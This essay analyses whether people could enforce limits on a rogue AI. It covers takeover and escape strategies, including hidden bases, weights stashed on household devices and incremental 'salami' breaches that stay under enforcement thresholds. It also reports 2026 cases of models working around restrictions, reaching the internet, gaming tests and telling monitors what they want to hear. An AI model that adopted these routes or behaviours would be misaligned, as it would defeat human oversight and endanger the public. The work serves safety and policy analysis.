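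Three researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons lab, doubt that deterrence would work against a powerful rogue AI. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect once an AI can copy itself, manipulate information, and secure its own computing power or energy. They also note that sophisticated cyber attacks can be hard to trace, and people can't retaliate without identifying the attacker. Developers make the problem worse by training AI on public discussions of how to detect and stop it, which they compare to giving an adversary one's war plans.

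Much of this argument depends on the AI being able to secure what it needs to run. Until it can, people can threaten its supplies, and it has a reason to avoid open conflict if it cares about continuing. Generous and colleagues do not show that any current system has this ability.

### Could it keep running without people?

In all these tests, people provided the electricity and maintained the computers. An AI that had taken over a data centre would rely on different people over time.

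| Time since the takeover | What the AI would need | Who provides it now |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Electricity and cooling | Power companies and data-centre staff |
| Months | Repairs, spare parts and fuel for generators | Technicians, manufacturers and drivers |
| Years | New chips and power equipment | Factories, mines and thousands of suppliers |

Software could do some of this work, such as ordering parts or scheduling repairs. To replace the people altogether, the AI would need robots that could mend power lines, run factories and build more robots. Making chips would probably be hardest, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced ones. Zero Energy does not test whether an AI could do any of this.

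How much independence an AI needs depends on how long the conflict would last. If it could force people to give in within a week, it would need only a week's supplies. If people survived the first attacks and kept fighting, the AI's equipment would gradually fail, so a long war would favor humans, as it favored North Vietnam.

People can use this dependence only if they know where the AI is running and can bear the losses from cutting it off. The AI could also hire people who did not know whom they were working for. Its need for human labour would give people less power if it needed only a few workers.

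### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Many accounts of AI takeover assume a superintelligence, a system far cleverer than any person, that invents new weapons or easily manipulates people. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who now works at Anthropic, argued that AIs of roughly human ability could also defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He assumed that the AIs would cooperate against people, and set aside why they would want to.

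Karnofsky's estimate of their numbers starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. He used figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and supposed that the first system able to do any job a person could do remotely would arrive around 2036. It would take about 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The computing power used for training could therefore run it for

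10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 320 million years.

The developer could use this to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That equals 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and is over 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves.

| Operations to train | Operations per second to run | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | About 320 million |
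| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | About 32 million |
| 10²⁹ | 10¹⁵ | About 3 million |

The first row uses Karnofsky's figures, which assume that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. The second row uses Cotra's estimate. The third row also assumes that training takes a tenth as much computing power, which reduces the number of copies further because the developer would have less computing power to reuse. Karnofsky thought the numbers would be larger if such an AI arrived later, since training it would have used more computing power. Even 3 million skilled workers who never slept would be a formidable opponent.

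The calculation assumes that the developer can still afford the computers after training. Karnofsky answered that a system this valuable would easily attract more money. Prices in Zero Energy suggest how much the developer might need. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost and time come to about $11 an hour. At that rate, running a million copies for a year would cost about $96 billion, and running 300 million would cost about $29 trillion. But prices fall quickly. The median cost of solving the range fell by about 60 per cent from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. An AI using stolen computers would not pay for them, but it would still be limited by how many exist.

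Karnofsky then describes how a large number of AIs might gain power. They could earn money by trading or writing software and use it to rent more computers. They would be most vulnerable while they still depended on a few large data centres that people could attack or switch off. To get through this period, they would need a safe base. They might get one by persuading or paying people to buy property for them, or by using a company's servers for their own plans while appearing to do their jobs. They could then design weapons and build robots from there. Governments might hesitate to attack them once they could do enough damage.

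He also considers a world where people are careful and run few advanced AIs. Much computing power would then go unused, and a single AI that escaped could use it to multiply. People would also have fewer AIs to help them respond.

The argument is strongest on the first test, since millions of skilled attackers could do great harm. It is weaker on survival and independence. Before the AIs had their own factories, human helpers would have to buy the buildings and install the machines, and any of them might reveal what the AIs were doing. Karnofsky's premise also removes a serious obstacle, which is that AIs from different developers might have different goals and fight each other. Copies of one model would find it easier to cooperate, but a weakness people found in one copy would probably exist in all of them.

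### AI systems on the human side

The main reply to Karnofsky is that people would have AIs too. If most AI systems stayed loyal, they could watch for a rogue one, repair the flaws it meant to exploit and help fight it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has explored a strong version of this idea, the strategy-stealing assumption. If people had AIs they could trust, those AIs could copy whatever strategy a rogue AI used, and the outcome would depend mainly on the resources each side started with.

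AISI has shown how AI can help defenders by using leading models to examine its own computer systems. It reports that one model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data. The attack combined five steps that a routine review would probably have missed, and finding it cost less than £150. Defenders have an advantage in this kind of work because they can search their own network before an attacker arrives, but they still have to fix what they find.

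AI helpers could balance a large rogue force only if they were loyal, comparably capable and trusted with comparable power. Loyalty is hard to guarantee because the systems may share the same faults. Suppose 100 million copies are running, divided equally among five models from different developers. If only one model turned against people, loyal copies would outnumber rogue ones by four to one. But if the cause were a training method that all five developers used, there might be no loyal copies.

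Results on the Zero Energy range show why comparable capability matters. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. If people had only the older model to defend them and the newer one went rogue, running more copies of the older model might not make up for what it couldn't do. Defenders might manage with a weaker model if they had time to prepare and knew their own systems well. But neither side could be sure how much that would help, so both would be less certain about who would win.

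Trusting the helpers with comparable power is difficult for a different reason. An AI that only advised people would have to wait for their decisions while a rogue AI acted within seconds. To respond as quickly, it would need authority to disconnect computers and change who could use them, which a disloyal AI would also want. People who doubted their AIs' loyalty would therefore withhold the authority that made the AIs useful, or switch them off. In one scenario exercise in Washington, the players responded to a rogue AI by unplugging all the world's AI servers. This took months, and by then a copy of the AI was hiding on a few computers. The players had also switched off the systems that might have helped to find it. The exercise can't show that this would happen, but it shows how a cautious response could remove people's best help.

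People could limit the danger by trusting AI helpers with only some tasks, such as isolating infected networks. RAND has examined a narrower form of this idea, specialised AI that attacks a rogue one, among other last-resort measures. But limited authority would give the rogue AI a reason to move to a different level of escalation. If the loyal systems could defend computer networks but not direct drones or factories, the rogue AI would do better to shift the conflict to drones or factories, where people would have to respond without the loyal systems' help.

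## The June 2026 withdrawal of two AI models and the enforcement of human limits

So far, people have enforced most limits on AI by giving orders to the companies that run it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied that evening by disabling both models for all its customers. Nobody asked the models to do anything, so the case isn't evidence of whether an AI would accept a limit. But it helps explain how limits hold. Someone has to be able to make breaking a rule worse than keeping it, and be willing to accept any losses from doing so.

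In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the system that grew out of the order "de facto" licensing. Developers now need government approval in practice, although no law requires it.

### The order and its legal basis

Fable and Mythos were the same underlying model. Fable had safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos had some of them removed and went to fewer customers. Ten days before the order, President Trump had told officials in an executive order to design a voluntary framework under which developers would show the government new models before release. That executive order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement.

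The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it cut off access for all of them.

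The government was apparently concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had reportedly used one to make Fable do cybersecurity work it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company to cooperate. The government didn't publish its evidence, so outsiders can't judge how serious the danger was.

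The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a way to tell a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis uncertain. The department relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

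It was also unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Fable's users receive only its answers, never its weights or source code. Commerce could argue that a rival might copy much of the model's ability by training another model on enough of those answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that the rules don't count sharing a program's machine-readable code with a foreigner as this kind of export, even though an engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

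### Who bore the cost, and how it ended

The withdrawal mainly hurt people the government was not trying to stop. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it withdrew. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, warned that companies with Fable built into their software could face interruptions even if all their staff were American. They could switch to an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available, but might first have to check that it met their legal and contractual obligations.

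Foreign governments also saw that they could lose access overnight. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned that cutting off access would harm both the economies that relied on American AI and the companies that sold it. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out that customers can download the leading Chinese models and run them anywhere, out of reach of an American order. By mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Their share had already been growing for over a year, so the figure doesn't show how many customers the order drove away.

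The order was easy to enforce because one company controlled access to both models. If the models' weights had been public, no single company could have cut off access. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that export controls have historically worked far worse on software and data than on physical goods. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still work once a model's weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints.

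On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos remained limited to approved American organisations, although exporting it no longer required a licence.

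The limit on Mythos therefore outlasted the order that imposed it. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

Other developers knew this too. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and according to Axios it received approval for a broad launch on 8 July. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, describes the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later model. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) similarly suggests that developers have probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. This is plausible,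 but OpenAI might have agreed anyway. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, though he disliked the government choosing his customers.

### The step behind a rule

The June order was one of the milder possible enforcement measures. It cut off customers' access to the models, but Anthropic kept them and its American staff could still run them. If a company refused such an order, or an AI resisted it, the authorities would need a stronger measure.

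| Step | Who can take it | What makes it costly |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw access | The developer | Customers lose the service |
| Stop the system | The developer or a cloud company | Everything that runs on the system stops |
| Cut the power | The data centre or electricity company | Other users of the building lose service too |
| Seize the hardware | Police or armed forces | It takes force, and perhaps action in another country |

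Each step supports the one above it in the table. Anthropic had reason to withdraw access because defying export controls can bring heavy fines and, for wilful violations, prison. An AI can't go to prison, so humans would have to back any limit on it with a threat such as retraining or shutdown.

Simple arithmetic shows when people would enforce a limit. Let b be the harm a breach does, and suppose that enforcement would undo it. Let c be the damage that enforcement itself causes, r the chance that the AI retaliates, and L the loss if it does. Enforcement is worthwhile only if

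b > c + rL.

The right-hand side is the largest breach that people will tolerate. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | c | r | L | Largest breach people tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI can't retaliate and few people rely on it | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
| The AI may retaliate | 1 | 10% | 50 | 6 |
| The AI can't retaliate, but many people rely on it | 6 | 0 | – | 6 |
| The AI may retaliate and many people rely on it | 6 | 10% | 50 | 11 |

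In the second row, the AI can get away with any breach that harms people by less than 6. Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) describes how an opponent exploits this through "salami tactics", taking so little at a time that no single loss is worth a fight. His example is a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in. If nobody objects, he stands up, then starts to wade, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

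An AI might keep a password it should have given up, use it to get extra computing power, and then use that power to run copies of itself. Suppose each such step does people 5 units of harm and lets the AI do 10 more units of damage if it retaliates. People will at first tolerate a breach of up to 6 units, and that limit rises by 1 with each step. After ten steps the AI has done 50 units of harm, and people will now tolerate a breach of 16. They would have acted if the AI had tried to do all 50 at the start.

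People could defend themselves by adding up small breaches and responding to the total, but they would have to notice the breaches and see that they were connected. It also helps to ban something outright rather than limit it, for the same reason that "no gas" was easier to keep than "some gas". "No internet access" is much easier to police than "no unreasonable use of the internet". Schelling also observed that a threat is more believable if the person making it can divide it into small parts, because he can carry out the first few to show that he means the rest. A threat to cut off a data centre's power over a stray password is hard to believe, but people can punish a small breach by withdrawing one of the AI's permissions.

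Dependence has the same effect as retaliation in this calculation. The tolerated breach is the same in the second and third rows, although the AI in the third row threatens nobody and may not even be misaligned. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) calls the extreme case "slow capture". Over several years, people come to rely on AI in one important sector after another, lose the skills to manage without it and let oversight decay. Eventually, they may be unable to agree to switch it off.

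Dependence on Fable was still low when the June order came, because the model had been out for only a few days and customers could return to older ones. A similar order after five years of use in hospitals and banks would have been far more disruptive. The government also lost little by giving the order, which made it easier to give. A developer would lose revenue by withdrawing its own model, so it might tolerate larger breaches than the government would.

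### What the models did in 2026

Developers' own tests provide more direct evidence on whether limits constrain AI systems. On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cyber evaluations and stopped all such evaluations the same day, after seeing signs that Claude may have reached the internet. The incidents involved three models, including Mythos 5, and the earliest was in April. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the monitoring and filters that Anthropic adds to public versions.

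On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken further unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. These occurred during evaluations and in the company's own use of the model. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

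These incidents show that models did not reliably respect limits they ran into while working on a task, but not that any model weighed the chance of punishment and decided to risk it. A model that treats a blocked page as a technical problem hasn't challenged anyone's authority, and a clearer instruction might have stopped it. However, intent matters less if the habit is common, because a system that routinely works around small obstacles could take many slices without planning to.

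The developer kept the upper hand in both cases. Nothing suggests that the models resisted when Anthropic stopped the tests, and suspending internet access mainly made its research less realistic. In the terms used above, r was close to zero and c was small. Detection was the weak point, since the April incidents went unnoticed for about three months. The suspension applied only to evaluations. Customers pay for agents partly because they can use the web, so cutting off that access would cost Anthropic much more.

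The most worrying report is also the hardest to assess. In a November article for Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources on the widening gap between AI's power and human control. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarises their accounts of tests in which keeping internal models under control had become "difficult or, at times, impossible". According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the sources worried mainly that training with rewards teaches models to game their tests and bypass safeguards, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy their monitors.

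More than two dozen sources is a lot, and people inside the two companies are well placed to know. But the published summaries don't describe the tests, so we can't tell what "impossible" meant. A model that broke every rule in an experiment might still have stopped as soon as somebody ended the run. Some of the sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

The companies' replies show that an order like the one in June would not be enough. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, but added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Withdrawing a model from customers prevents them from misusing it, but a model that is itself dangerous is still running on the developer's computers, often with access to valuable research and code.

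### What governments lack in an emergency

If a developer could not stop such a system, governments would have to take over, and several studies suggest they are not ready. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that governments and companies had no common framework for analysing a loss of control, no agreement on its best warning signs, and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Detection relied mostly on the developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Containment might fail if an AI gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

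*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, worrying behaviour appears only in research or controlled tests, and at level 2 it appears in isolated cases in ordinary use. At level 5, control has broken down and corrections no longer work. The incidents Anthropic reported in October are hard to place on this scale because many began in tests but affected real websites. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two crisis exercises that exposed a gap in policymakers' knowledge of the consequences of losing control. A shared scale would help policymakers most if they agreed beforehand what to do at each level.

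Gruetzemacher matches types of incident with responses, using the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control. The definition covers systems that operate outside anyone's control where regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". Governments need a response plan for the extremely costly cases, but no plan can help once regaining control is impossible, so people can only prepare beforehand to keep more cases from reaching that point.

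This division also shows that resolve matters only while recovery is possible. People then still have a step that would work, and the outcome depends partly on whether they will accept the extreme losses it would bring.

Gruetzemacher divides the measures into three classes. One is for a hostile AI, and another is for accidents, such as many AI systems interacting faster than people can follow.

| Class | Against a hostile AI | After an accident |
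|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, AI countermeasures | Automatic off-switches, sandboxes, points where a human must approve |
| 1 | Closing networks, denying the AI computing power, international action | Emergency shutdown orders, splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns across several countries |

Accidents call for automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading when share prices crash. Against a hostile AI, officials would authorise each step deliberately and keep it in place until they were sure the threat was gone. That could take a long time, because an AI could, for example, hide parts of its weights on many household devices, with a program to reassemble them when the news suggested that people were relaxing their guard.

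Gruetzemacher borrows the ladder from Kahn and Schelling but uses it mainly to keep the response proportionate and decide who may authorise it, and less to send signals. As a rough rule, people should take a measure once the incident is about as damaging as the measure itself. But a hostile AI could exploit this rule by staying just below the threshold while it spread. If closing a network did 100 units of damage, and the AI's damage started at 10 and doubled every week, the AI's damage would not pass 100 until the fifth week. An AI that needed only a month to establish itself elsewhere would by then have moved the incident towards "impossible". Officials would therefore have to count the harm they expected as well as the harm already done.

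Food reserves and backup power would reduce the damage from a shutdown, so leaders would be more willing to order one. Gruetzemacher argues that this would also help to deter a hostile AI, which would have more reason to believe the threat. In the earlier arithmetic, backups that cut c from 6 to 2 would also lower the largest tolerated breach in the third row from 6 to 2. He also suggests making robots depend on regular authorisation from human-controlled equipment, and giving power stations physical shutdown controls that no one could bypass over a network. These measures would reduce the harm an AI could do in retaliation. But Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection, verification and international coordination, and would be hard to use without them.

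### Limits that need no threat

Many limits hold without a threat behind them. Fear of the police is rarely the main reason people don't steal from their friends. An AI might likewise respect a limit because it cares about what the limit protects, or because it accepts that people are entitled to set it. Such an AI would gain nothing it valued by breaking the limit, so neither side's power to escalate would matter. It would also respect the limit when nobody could catch it, which a threat can't achieve.

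Anthropic's behaviour in June shows why this is hard to confirm from outside. The company obeyed an order it thought mistaken. It said that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process, but it didn't think this order met that standard. It may have complied partly out of respect for the law, but it also faced severe penalties for refusing. An AI that accepted a shutdown it disagreed with would leave the same doubt about its motives, which would matter most if the AI later became strong enough to refuse safely.

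The 2026 incidents suggest that training has not yet made values reliable enough to replace enforcement. The models Anthropic stopped in July had received safety training, and some still exceeded their limits. These failures don't show that training can't work, since a model might hold to important limits and be careless about small ones, as many people are.

A limit can also rest on mutual benefit, which requires only that both sides do better by keeping the arrangement. Barnett's case for giving AIs legal freedoms relies on this, and the June dispute ended in such a bargain. Anthropic got its customers back, and the government got warnings about security risks and a say in future releases. But Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls, so the bargain still had a threat behind it. Without a threat, a limit based on mutual benefit lasts only while both sides benefit.

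People could rely on values and mutual benefit for everyday conduct and keep enforcement for when those fail. But in Saklakov's model, a greater risk of shutdown can give an AI more reason to rebel, so threatening shutdown too freely could turn a cooperative but self-interested system against people. An AI that didn't mind being shut down would not react this way. Developers could test which kind they have by giving a model chances to break a limit when it believes nobody is watching. That test becomes less useful as models get better at recognising tests and at telling their monitors what they want to hear.

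## RAND's study of last-resort measures against a rogue AI

An order to a developer achieves nothing if the AI is running on computers the developer doesn't control. If copies of it had spread around the world and threatened to bring down governments, people might consider measures that would badly damage their own societies too. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three such measures for RAND: nuclear explosions in space, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI that would attack the rogue one. He concluded that none was likely to be reliable.

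Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". For RAND's study, he chose measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He set aside high-powered microwave weapons and missile strikes on power stations because they would be hard to use on that scale. The rogue AI in his scenario has spread worldwide or is about to, can act in the physical world, and can keep running without people. It therefore has most of what it would need for escalation dominance, and people need a measure that would remove that advantage.

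### Nuclear bursts in space

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and antennas on the ground. The aim would be to destroy the electronics the AI runs on. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, and a bigger warhead hardly raises this peak. A field of that strength would put 500 volts into a one-centimetre antenna, which could permanently damage small components connected to it.

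Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse. Metal walls without windows cut it tenfold, so the same antenna indoors would pick up only 50 volts. Brick and concrete weaken it less, but still significantly, and many devices have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer suspects that large computing centres are among the better-shielded buildings. Power lines are more exposed because long wires collect more energy. A pulse might therefore black out a region and leave the computers in its data centres intact, though nobody can find out how much would survive without setting off a real pulse.

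The area is another problem. One burst can affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half the peak strength. Only about 100,000 square kilometres get more than three-quarters of it. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

(150,000,000 × 0.1)/100,000 = 150 bursts.

The mainland United States alone would need 50 to 100 bursts. They would have to come one after another because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them, and nobody knows how long that takes.

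The pulse is impractical if the AI could be running anywhere. If people knew where it was, they would need far fewer weapons, but they could usually cut the power to the buildings it was running in instead. The main exception is a data centre in a country that refuses to switch it off, and a nuclear burst over that country could start a war.

### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself to new computers and coordinating the copies it already had. The internet has no central off switch, so Vermeer considered three ways to disable most of it.

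| Method | What it would take | How the AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Make the largest networks withdraw the routes they advertise to others | Control of nearly all those companies, most of them probably outside the United States | New routes through smaller or private networks |
| Shut down the root servers of the domain name system | Control of 12 operators, nine of them based in the United States | Numerical addresses and stored records |
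| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Private links and satellites |

The second method, disrupting the domain name system, looks the most practical. The system converts website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Many computers keep copies of its records, so most look-ups would keep working for about a day. But the system exists because people find names easier to use than numbers, and a capable AI could do without it. The disruption would therefore cut people off from most websites but might barely hinder the AI.

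The physical method is more robust but much harder. There are over 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. This would slow the AI's spread, but also disrupt banking, traffic control and the armed forces. People would still have to find and delete all existing copies of the AI, without using the internet.

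### Releasing another AI

The third option would use AI tools in two ways. One is "digital vermin", an idea from Vermeer's colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would have to adapt faster than the rogue AI could remove them. Ideally, they would contain an off-switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find it first.

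The other tool, a "hunter/killer AI", would track down copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would need to be strong enough to win and still obey people, and Vermeer doubts it could do both. Restrictions that kept it obedient could make it lose to an unrestricted opponent. Its advantage is that people could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to find computing power on machines it had broken into. Vermeer thinks tools like these are more likely to work than the other two options, though they remain highly speculative.

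Vermeer suggests using AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and nuclear bursts only if everything else fails. Each step would make it harder to go back to the one before, since a hunter/killer AI can't chase copies across a network that people have switched off, and the pulse from a nuclear burst could destroy the power supply it needs. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed the paper before publication, would use the AI tools after people had contained the rogue AI by cutting its power or networks, because the tools can't contain it quickly themselves.

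### Which side would suffer more?

According to Vermeer, the pulse should be used only if it would harm the AI's ability to threaten people more than it would harm people's ability to respond. This is a test of escalation dominance, because it depends on which side would be stronger after the pulse. If the AI had shielded robots or stored backups, it could recover while people still lacked the electricity, telephones and computers they needed to fight it, and the escalation would have given the AI the advantage.

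Passing the test isn't enough, because the damage also makes victory worth less. Some invented figures show by how much. Suppose a pulse would leave people with 60 per cent of their capabilities and the AI with 30 per cent, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total. Victory is worth 100 to people without a pulse and 60 after one, and defeat is worth nothing. If people's chance of winning is p without the pulse, with it the chance becomes

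0.6p/(0.6p + 0.3(1 − p)) = 2p/(1 + p).

People gain by using the pulse only if p is below 20 per cent, the range in which 60 × 2p/(1 + p) is more than 100p.

| Chance of winning without a pulse | Chance with a pulse | Value to people without it | Value to people with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 50 | 40 |
| 20% | 33% | 20 | 20 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 5 | 5.7 |

The pulse improves people's odds in every row, but it's worth using only in the last row, where they have almost lost. If the AI kept 60 per cent of its capabilities and people kept only 30 per cent of theirs, the pulse would make people worse off whatever their starting chances.

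People have good reason to wait until they are desperate before using the pulse, but the AI can use the delay to shield its computers and store backups. By the time the pulse is worth the damage it does, it might no longer hurt the AI more than it hurts people.

### What other governments would see

The pulse must also not lead other nuclear powers to strike back. American warheads exploding overhead and disabling their electricity would look to them like the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer expects that without prior communication, even partners of the United States might respond in kind. The gaps between bursts would increase this risk, because other governments would see one explosion after another without knowing when they would stop.

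An honest explanation might not be enough to prevent escalation. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* treats nuclear pulses as a possible weapon against an enemy's military AI. It found that escalation depends mainly on the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties, and much less on the involvement of AI. The study concerns fighting between states, but it suggests that a government whose hospitals had lost power would react to the outage, whatever Washington said it was aiming at.

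So the United States could gain the advantage over the AI and still cause a nuclear war with Russia or China. Kennedy faced a similar problem over Cuba, where he could win but feared that the Soviets would respond in Berlin.

### When would an AI believe the threat?

Vermeer treats all three options as brute force and deliberately leaves out attempts to deter the AI. But an AI might hold back for fear of such measures if it thought people would really use them. In the first row of the table, it should doubt that they would. Using the pulse there leaves people with 40 instead of 50, so once the AI has broken a limit, they do better to tolerate it, and an AI that can work this out will ignore the threat.

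Schelling illustrated the "threat that leaves something to chance" with two mountaineers arguing while roped together beside a crevasse. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells the example. Neither climber would believe a threat to jump, but one of them can move closer to the edge, where either might slip. People could similarly shut down networks one region at a time, with some risk of a wider collapse that nobody intended. This works only if the AI would suffer in the collapse. If it had safe backups, the growing danger would frighten only people.

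An AI would have more reason to believe the threat if people had little left to lose, as in the table's last row. The food reserves and backup power that Gruetzemacher recommends could make the threat believable much earlier. If these measures raised the value of victory after a pulse from 60 to 80, people would gain by using the pulse whenever their chance of winning was below 60 per cent.

Governments could also give up control of the decision, as Ellsberg's blackmailer does by binding himself irrevocably. Gruetzemacher suggests that the people who run critical infrastructure might need standing instructions to shut it down if leaders could no longer reach them. But a false alarm could then cut off food, water and medical care for huge numbers of people. An AI that expected to survive the shutdown better than people could also trigger it deliberately by cutting the leaders' communications.

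As with a threat of shutdown, the AI must also believe that people will hold back if it does.

### Does the AI have to be everywhere?

Extreme measures make sense only if local ones can't reach the AI. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that shutting down an AI is relatively straightforward while it is confined to data centres, but that finding many copies on consumer hardware could be practically impossible. According to Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. But John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the idea of a model popping up all over the world "completely unrealistic", because the smartest models need huge data centres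 and few places could host them.

If Thickstun is right, people could still deal with an escaped model by cutting the power to a fairly short list of buildings, but they would have to know which ones. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, points out that an AI could rent computers from a company that did not know who its customer was. People might also find the right computers too late. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that other people and systems may already have acted on what the AI produced, and switching it off would not reverse those actions.

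Vermeer also leaves out persuasion and bargaining, though he thinks they are probably critical to any overall strategy. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, gives a reason bargaining might work. It describes a hypothetical model that flees its developers because it considers building its own successor too risky. Such an AI would be trying to protect its goals while somewhat weak, so it might prefer a believable offer to preserve it over a war.

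### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND used an exercise called Robot Insurgency to explore how officials might handle such a crisis. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, including Vermeer (2025), describes four runs of the exercise, which began in spring 2025 and each involved a different group. The participants played senior members of the US National Security Council, which advises the president, and had two hours to recommend a response. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts.

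In the first turn, participants learned that a cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents were spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories. They had no known motives and did not communicate.

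The participants' preferred response in the first turn depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as the Taiwan Strait | Confrontation |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Cooperation if possible |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Rapid, close cooperation |

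Washington could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking China for help against an AI. Participants therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was behind the attack. They wanted to better protect critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have reached, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

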